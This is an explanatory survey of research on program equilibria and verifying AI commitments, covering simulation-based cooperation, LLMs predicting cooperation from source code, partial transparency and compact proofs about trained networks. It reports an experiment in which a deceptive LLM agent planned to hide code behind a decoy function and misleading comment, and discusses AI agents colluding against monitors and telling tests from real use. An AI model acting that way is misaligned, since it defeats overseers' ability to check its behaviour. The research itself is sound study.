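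Without shared randomness, the folk theorem fails in a game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector. With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Without it, suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both therefore hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

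More elaborate simulations cannot fix this. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no equilibrium of programs that learn about each other only by simulation gives full cooperation in the pirates' game. The theorem does not cover programs that punish an opponent by running forever.

### Running time when the calls branch

Oesterheld's original program starts at most one run at a time, but the newer programs start many. With t earlier rounds to reconstruct, a program runs both itself and at least one other program with t − 1 earlier rounds, and each of those does the same. The number of runs at least doubles with each extra round, so it is at least 2^t. If two programs use the same ε, the probability of having t earlier rounds is ε(1 − ε)^t, and the expected number of runs is at least the sum, over all t from 1 upwards, of

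ε(1 − ε)^t × 2^t = ε × (2(1 − ε))^t.

When ε is below 1/2, the terms of this sum keep growing, so the expected number is infinite. With ε = 0.05, each round is 0.95 times as likely as the one before but at least doubles the work, so each term is at least 1.9 times the previous one. Every game still ends with probability 1, but rare, extremely long games make the average infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with or without shared randomness, if at least two programs have ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite for every program whose ε is below 1.

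Almost all of these runs are repeats. With n players and t earlier rounds, at most n × t of them are distinct. With two programs and 20 earlier rounds, there are at least a million runs but at most 40 distinct ones. If the programs store each result and reuse it when the same run comes up again, the expected time becomes finite. It is then at most polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value that any player uses. This assumes that choosing an action also takes time polynomial in the length of the history.

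### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and loses a fixed amount of utility by doing so. The simulator learns the exact action the other player will take, then makes the best reply.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

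| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects it to defect and walks away. Bobble then shares enough of the code that she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI before she decides. If Alice always simulated, the AI would have to cooperate to earn anything. But if it always cooperated, she could save the $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, and Bobble would then profit if the AI defected. In the equilibrium with trust, both sides choose at random.

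1. Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Trusting blindly earns Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d on average. Simulating earns her 25(1 − d) − 7, because she walks away from a defector. These are equal when d is 7 per cent.
2. Let b be the probability that Alice trusts blindly instead of simulating. Bobble earns 25 if the AI cooperates and 150b if it defects. These are equal when b is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

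Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the price is c thousand dollars, d is c/100, Alice's average gain is 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars, and b is still 1/6.

| Price of simulation | Probability that the AI defects | Probability that Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2% | 5/6 | $22,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
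| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | 20% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lower price for checking makes the AI more reliable, but it doesn't make Alice check more often. She has to check just often enough to remove Bobble's temptation to defect, and that rate doesn't depend on what she pays. Kovařík and colleagues prove that equilibria generally follow this pattern except at a finite number of prices, where they change abruptly.

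But cheap simulation doesn't guarantee trust. At a price of $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI defects at least 72 per cent of the time. Simulation is then not worth its price, so Alice walks away without checking.

Bobble cannot see whether Alice has simulated its AI, so she can skip the check without being caught, unlike a player in Fortnow's game with discounted computing time. This is why some defection remains whenever simulating lowers her payoff, even slightly.

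Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without simulation. In other games, simulation can harm both players. Suppose two partners could start a business, and one of them would choose a password to protect the profits. If the other could easily simulate that choice, they could learn the password and steal the money, so the first partner would refuse to start the business.

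The trust game assumes that Alice can predict the AI's exact action even if it chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probabilities. If Alice trusts the AI, she gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. She will still trust it if she finds that it cooperates 99 per cent of the time. The owner can therefore reduce its rate of cooperation to 5/6, where Alice gains nothing on average from trusting it. She then cannot recover the cost of simulating, however small, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

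Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the AI partially without the AI being able to tell. With partial trust, she gains $10,000 if the AI cooperates and loses $25,000 if it doesn't. The AI's owner earns more when Alice trusts it fully, and the AI must cooperate at least 88 per cent of the time to keep that full trust. At that rate, Alice gains about $5,900 on average from full trust, enough to cover a simulation price of $2,000.

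In practice, the owner might supply fake code or change the AI after the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that a capable AI might be able to tell a simulation from the real interaction.

### Simulation compared with proof

Researchers disagree about whether it takes less compute to simulate a program or to prove something about it. Oesterheld argues that simulation is more efficient, because a naive search for a proof takes time exponential in the proof's length. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running the network.

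Critch and colleagues reply that a well-designed proof search could be more efficient than mutual simulation, because it can prioritize statements that resolve the circular reasoning all at once. Filan similarly told Oesterheld that the proof of cooperation between two copies of FairBot takes a fixed amount of work, while simulation takes longer as ε gets smaller and seems to go back and forth for no purpose.

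Oesterheld agreed that this was "basically right". He suggested that a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, could recognise when two ε-grounded programs are playing each other. The compiler could then choose the length of the chain at random without running it, or work out directly that both programs cooperate. Filan pointed out that such a compiler would itself be checking for some simple proofs.

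Checking a proof takes less compute than simulation if someone supplies the proof, because the checker only has to read it once, whereas two ε-grounded programs with ε = 0.05 need about 20 runs each. If nobody has a proof, searching for one could exceed any realistic compute limit, while the expected number of simulation runs is known in advance. Simulation is also easier to implement. Oesterheld published a version of his program in a Lisp-family language in 2018, whereas nobody appears to have reported a game between two running copies of FairBot(k). But a proof gives a stronger guarantee, because a simulation shows only what the opponent does with one set of random numbers.

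### When one program proves and the other simulates

Players can cooperate without agreeing on a method. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate with each other.

1. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
2. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
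3. Together, these steps show that if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. When the opponent is the ε-grounded program, that implication follows directly from the opponent's code, so the argument doesn't require Löb's theorem.

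PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded program. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector, but the ε-grounded program cooperates with a defector with probability ε. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires the opponent to defect in this test with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded program cooperates only with probability ε.

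Under these conditions, any two of the four programs are in equilibrium if ε is small enough. The limit on ε is 2/3 with Oesterheld's payoffs, which are 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector, and 1/2 with Howard's. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four.

Oesterheld's proofs place no limit on proof length. The argument for FairBot has the form that the bounded Löb theorem requires, so it should also work for FairBot(k) when k is large. He warns that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot.

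A game between FairBot(k) and the ε-grounded program does not create a long chain of simulations, because FairBot(k) does not run its opponent. The ε-grounded program runs FairBot(k) at most once, but that run includes FairBot(k)'s whole proof search. Unless someone supplies the proof, a player who chose simulation to avoid the search still needs enough compute to run it.

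## Language models that read one another's programs

FairBot(k) searches for a proof of what its opponent will do, and the ε-grounded program runs its opponent to find out. A language model can instead read the opponent's source code and judge what it does, much as a human programmer would. This takes a few seconds to a minute and works on ordinary code, but the judgement can be wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often models judge correctly, and then had models write programs for one another to read.

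### Predicting cooperation from source code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. The programs average 76 lines, and the longest has 278. A model reads one program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to establish the right answers.

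Comments and names can reveal a program's strategy, so the researchers also prepared two altered versions of each program that behave the same as the original. One has no comments and gives classes meaningless names. The other replaces every name with a random string. Most models answered once immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. The exceptions were reasoning models such as o4-mini, which already work through a problem before answering.

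| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, with reasoning | Scrambled names, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Writing out the reasoning takes extra compute, and weak models gained the most from it. Mistral Small was right less than half the time when it answered immediately, and its accuracy nearly doubled when it reasoned first. Kimi K2's accuracy rose by less than seven percentage points.

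Scrambling names lowered Qwen's accuracy by 9.5 points but o4-mini's by only 3.4. How legible a program is therefore depends on the verifier, as it does with FairBot(k).

Models were also less accurate on the 85 programs that make random choices, partly because even a perfect reader could not always be sure what such a program would do. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting.

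Even the highest score in the test, o4-mini's 88 per cent on the version without comments or class names, means about 29 wrong answers. The scores also combine mistaking a cooperator for a defector, which loses the checker a chance to cooperate, with mistaking a defector for a cooperator, which gets the checker exploited.

An accuracy of 85 per cent could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile if the mistakes were random. Suppose a checker judges any program correctly with probability a, and cooperates when it expects cooperation. With Howard's payoffs, a program that cooperates with this checker earns 2a on average, and one that defects earns

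3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a.

Cooperating earns more when a is above 3/4. At 0.85, it earns 1.7 and defecting earns 1.3.

But an author with access to the same model can keep rewriting a defecting program until the model misjudges it, and then earn 3 every time. The benchmark's scores do not measure how well models resist code designed to mislead them, because its strategies come from a library for studying the repeated game. FairBot(k) cannot be fooled this way because its check is sound.

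### Programs rewritten after every match

In a second experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 played each other over ten matches. Before each match, each copy described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played ten rounds. Each copy could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match, along with the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the experiment ten times.

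Each program also received its opponent's current source code as text and could analyse it during the match. But the program could not consult a language model, so it could apply only the tests its author had built in.

The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector one point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three objectives:

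- **Payoff maximisers** tried to get the highest score they could.
- **Cooperative agents** also sought a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- **Deceptive agents** could mislead the opponent where this helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents all generally did best against cooperative agents. The deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show these payoffs in a chart without giving exact values.

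In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move, choose the best response, and hide that its program was doing this. It told the programmer, another call to the same model, to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither, and the simulation was easy to see in the code.

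Programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The models still responded to each other between matches. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classed only 9.9 per cent of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat, which does not require reading code. Repetition therefore explains much of the cooperation in these games, so the results are weak evidence that models would cooperate by reading code in a one-shot game.

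Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over regardless of the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the type that prevailed depended on the starting mix.

A smaller experiment tried to avoid the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to detect similar code, with tools such as keyword searches, and cooperate with it. Over ten games of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested falling back on tit-for-tat when the comparison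 was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code and how much from reciprocity.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the code-prediction test or the rewriting games with 2026 models. The accuracy figures therefore describe older models, and stronger ones may do better.

Newer models still defect when they know nothing about each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on one-shot games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, and all six defected throughout.

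The closest recent experiment, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), uses short plain-English documents instead of code as the players' strategies. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps everything. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions needed to pair each of nine strategies with every strategy, including itself. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of those decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

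This agreement does not measure accuracy, because a document has no behaviour apart from how a model interprets it. One of the strategies, Mirror, shares only with recipients that would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. Löb's theorem resolves the same ambiguity for two copies of FairBot(k), but Mirror's choice depends on the model's interpretation, and Claude chose sharing. A player relying on Mirror must therefore also rely on the model that will interpret it.

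Mirror finished first in the tournament, and a strategy that always takes finished last. Glass calculates that a player gains about five times as much when the dictator shares with it as it gives up by sharing when it is the dictator. Authors therefore have a strong reason to make clear that they are willing to share. A model can recognise that willingness in many wordings, but will sometimes misread a strategy.

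### Partial transparency

An agent often has neither the source code nor a full description of the other agent. It may know only that the other agent uses the same underlying model, or it may be able to question that agent without seeing its weights. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule, called a transparency map, determines which belief each possible opponent produces.

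The game is an ordinary program game if the rule always identifies the opponent with certainty, and a one-shot game if the rule produces the same belief for every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues treat the rule as something a designer could choose, for example to stop AI agents from colluding when they are supposed to monitor each other.

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change its action without changing what the other side observes. More exactly, for any program it might submit, any belief it might receive and any action x, there must be another program that

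- produces the same belief in the opponent as the original program, and
- plays x when it receives the belief in question.

If both players have undetectable deviations, partial transparency adds nothing. Program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs then have exactly the same outcomes as ordinary Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises over actions.

1. Take a program equilibrium in which player 1's program plays a and player 2's plays b. Suppose that some other action x would earn player 1 more against b.
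2. Player 1 has a program that looks the same to player 2 as its current one, but plays x on the belief that player 1 now receives.
3. If player 1 switches to that program, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays b. Player 1 earns more, so the original pair was not an equilibrium after all.
4. Therefore a is a best reply to b. By the same argument b is a best reply to a, so the two actions form an ordinary Nash equilibrium.
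5. Conversely, if a and b form an ordinary equilibrium, two programs that always play them are a program equilibrium, because neither program responds to a switch by the other player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. This result does not hold under full transparency, because the opponent observes any change to a program.

Testing an AI system from outside may not overcome the limits on a verifier's compute. If player 2 sees only how player 1's program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, player 1 can change the program's behaviour on any other input without player 2 noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

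### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated the cases in between with their library of eight programs. They gave each program a level of caution, which is the minimum probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with for it to cooperate. Suppose FairBot(k) assigns probability 0.7 to facing another FairBot(k) and 0.3 to facing a defector. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. When it cooperates, it can be exploited, because the opponent may be the defector.

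The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Two programs are similar in one set of simulations if they take the same action against most of the library, and in the other if few edits would turn one's code into the other's. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

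The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ends there above the threshold.

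More cautious programs need more information to cooperate. Anything short of full transparency leaves some probability on every program in the library. Every program except the unconditional cooperator would defect against at least one of these, so with a caution of 1 it always defects.

Below the thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of transparency, all with signals based on behaviour, where populations cycle without settling and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

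These results assume that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the programs' budgets. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some separate ranges of low transparency.

A related threshold appears when players learn by gradually adjusting numerical parameters instead of choosing from a list of programs. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, derive how strongly each player's action must depend on the other's parameters before selfish learning moves toward cooperation rather than defection.

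Real language models can also change their behaviour abruptly in response to partial information. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in seven cases out of ten, and never at 100.

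Some models used the score s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that that player would otherwise defect. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice from theirs, which raises the threshold to three quarters.

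This reasoning differs from reasoning in a program game, because a model's defection does not cause the other player to respond. It also depends on whether the score is meaningful, which models did not always check. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise.

### Seeing the code without being able to analyse it

A checker may have its opponent's complete source code and still be unable to work out what the program will do. The theorem on undetectable deviations does not cover this case, because it treats any difference in the text as visible to the checker. But step 3 of the proof requires only that player 2's program respond as it did before. A reasonable inference, though not part of the published theorem, is that seeing the code adds nothing if both players can always change their action without changing the result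 of the other's check.

Disclosing a neural network's weights may not let other agents predict its behavior. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe the weights as opaque to other agents and have language models write strategies as readable code instead. Two companies could meet the formal definition of full transparency by exchanging their AI agents' weights. But if neither agent could tell from the weights whether the other would cooperate, either company could retrain its agent to defect without changing how the other agent responds.

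The comparison no longer holds when the checker can analyse at least some programs. If FairBot(k) can prove that a program cooperates, the program's owner cannot switch to defection without losing FairBot(k)'s cooperation. The exact-copy program gets the same protection without any analysis, because it detects every change to the text.

A committer can earn the trust of a checker with limited compute by writing a program simple enough for the checker to verify. The checker must be able to see the code, unless the committer has another way to prove what it does.

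Language models can interpret many programs that FairBot(k) could not analyse in practice, but if a model mistakes a defecting program for a cooperative one, the program's author can defect without being detected. A checker could reduce this risk by cooperating only when the model can explain why the opponent will cooperate and a separate test confirms the explanation. Like FairBot(k), it would then refuse to cooperate with some opponents that would have cooperated.

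## Short proofs about how a trained network behaves

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute what it does with a particular input. To rely on the network as a commitment, a checker must know how it will act on inputs that nobody has tried. A cryptographic proof that a particular run took place doesn't help, because it covers only that run. FairBot(k) would need a proof of at most k symbols about the network's behaviour. For a network with finitely many inputs, such a proof always exists if k is large enough, but it may be far too long to use.

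### Testing every input

The simplest proof is a complete record of the network running on every possible input. It establishes the network's accuracy exactly and requires no understanding of how the network works. But its length grows with the number of inputs, which is v^k for a network that reads k numbers with v possible values each. If v is 64, there are about 16.8 million inputs when k is 4 and about 1.3 × 10^36 when k is 20.

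A shorter proof has to cover many inputs with one argument, so it must use some regularity in the network's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such regularities by working out which algorithm a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to turn such findings into proofs.

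### An experiment with 151 small networks

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network was a very small transformer (the type of network used in language models) with one layer and one attention head, which assigns a weight to each number in the input and combines the numbers according to those weights. Training used less than 2.5 per cent of the possible sequences, and the networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy across all possible sequences.

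The researchers examined the inner workings of one network and found a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. Measurements on the other networks fitted this description.

Each proof shows that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of all sequences. The first part is a mathematical argument that a particular calculation on the weights of any network with this design never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second part is a record of that calculation for one network. The argument is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Researchers need to find the argument only once, but a checker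 has to go through a new calculation for each network.

They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks. The table lists five of the strategies and the average accuracy each guaranteed.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, approximating two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |
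| Subcubic, with cruder approximations of the same parts | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last three take about the same number of operations here because the networks are so small. The approximations would save more operations in larger networks.

### How the cubic proof works

Running the network on every input takes a number of operations proportional to v^(k+1) × k × d, where d is the length of the network's internal vectors (32 in this experiment). The cubic strategy takes a number proportional to v³k².

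1. Separate the network's output into the part that comes through the attention head and the part that comes directly from the last number in the sequence. The last number matters separately because the network gives its answer at that position.
2. Suppose the largest number is 50, and the sequence also contains 7 and 12. The attention head produces a weighted average, so 7 and 12 together cannot push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of them would if it filled both places. Gross and colleagues prove this while allowing for the fact that replacing a number also changes the weights.
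3. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most v³ such combinations.
4. For each combination, check every possible count of the third number, assuming the least favourable order. There are up to k counts, and each check takes about k operations, which gives v³k² in total.

Some sequences end in 31 and contain 50 once, with two smaller numbers in the remaining places. The 50 can go in any of three places, and each smaller number can take 50 values, so there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. The strategy covers them with 50 checks, one for each possible smaller number. If 45 of those numbers pass, the network must be right on all 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences whose two smaller numbers are both among them. The proof counts the other 1,425 as errors, even though the network may answer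 many of them correctly, which is one reason the guarantee is lower than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on longer sequences or a wider range of numbers. With numbers from 0 to 63, the cubic strategy gave these results.

| Numbers in each sequence | Operations to run every input | Operations for the cubic proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% |
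| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% |

Running the network on every possible input of twenty numbers would take about 2^70 times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes.

An average accuracy of 95 per cent may not be enough for a checker if someone else chooses the input, because that person could choose one from the remaining 5 per cent. The cubic proof is more useful than its average suggests, because a checker can see which groups of sequences it covers and rely on the network only for those. The same approach can bound any behaviour that someone can specify formally. But "cooperates" may be harder to specify than "outputs the largest number", except in a game with two labelled actions.

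### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

A subcubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it finds the worst case for each part of the network separately and adds these up. If the worst cases come from different inputs, the proof allows for a combination that can never occur.

Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is a number from 0 to 63. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 63. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case. This raised the subcubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same number of operations.

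A better explanation of a network can strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The subcubic proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number gave tighter bounds for networks that fit this description more closely. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports on later work with networks that carry out group operations, such as adding hours on a clock. A more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

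*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a test for explanations from any source. Researchers convert an explanation into a program that computes a guarantee from the network's weights. A tight guarantee is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short calculation is evidence that it is simple. Accuracy and simplicity conflict, because a simpler explanation usually leaves out more of what the network does.

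### Why small errors add up

A proof has to assume the worst about anything its explanation leaves out. In the number networks, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices. That product is very close to a simple pattern, with one component about 620 times as strong as the next, so assuming the worst about the small remainder weakens the guarantee only slightly.

To avoid the multiplication, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix separately. The individual errors were small, but the researchers had no short argument to rule out the errors reinforcing one another, so they had to assume this happened. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

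More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a rule for carrying an error bound through a network. If the bound after one layer is ε, the bound after the next is

K × ε + r,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and r is the new error from approximating that layer. If K is 2 and r is 0.01 in every layer, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer. The real errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if it includes a reason why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks no short reason exists.

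The 2026 paper uses this rule to outline how software could construct proofs that researchers previously had to write by hand for each task. The method starts from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of the first network's layers as a combination of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The bound is informative within one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each position separately, but for the whole model the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

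Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. This raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoders reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before. A committer could use extra training in this way to make an explanation easier to check, without changing the network itself.

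### Estimates that give up certainty

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might avoid compounding errors by estimating what usually happens instead of assuming the worst. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center developed such a method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The method estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

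The method starts from the mean and spread of the inputs, then uses the weights to work out how each layer changes the means and correlations of its neurons' values. More detailed versions also track cumulants, statistics that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The method assumes the remaining terms are small and drops them, whereas a proof would have to bound them.

For networks with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a small typical error ε, while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². In tests with 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

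The method is especially good at estimating rare events, which matter to a checker because a network that defects very rarely will pass most tests. If a network defects on one input in 570,000, a checker that tries 5,695 random inputs has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a defection. With about the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of equally rare events, in this case unusually high outputs from random networks, with a typical error of less than 30 per cent.

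Their guarantees are averages over networks with random weights, so they do not cover a trained network. A committer could also choose weights for which the dropped terms are large. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained or deliberately chosen weights would require a record of how those weights were produced. A committer would then have to disclose both the network and how it arrived at it. Even if this worked, an estimate would not be sound, so a program that relied on one instead of a proof could cooperate with a defector.

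### The networks that formal verification can handle

Researchers in formal verification work with much larger networks, but they usually prove local properties. For example, they might prove that a network will classify a particular photograph the same way if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Leading tools calculate bounds on each neuron's possible values, layer by layer. If the final bounds are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again. Each split creates more cases, so the tool can run out of time on hard problems.

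An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks that entrants tried to verify, and the table gives some of them. The last column shows how many of a network's inputs could vary.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
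| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier for the TinyImageNet dataset | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

Entrants attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily solve every problem. The number of parameters alone is also a poor measure of difficulty. The lattice networks are large but have only two inputs, and some of the VGGNet16 problems involve changing a single pixel. The vision transformers are small because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either vision transformer.

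Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, which again included VGGNet16 and the vision transformers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The scoring favors soundness well over coverage, because a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark can total at most six hours.

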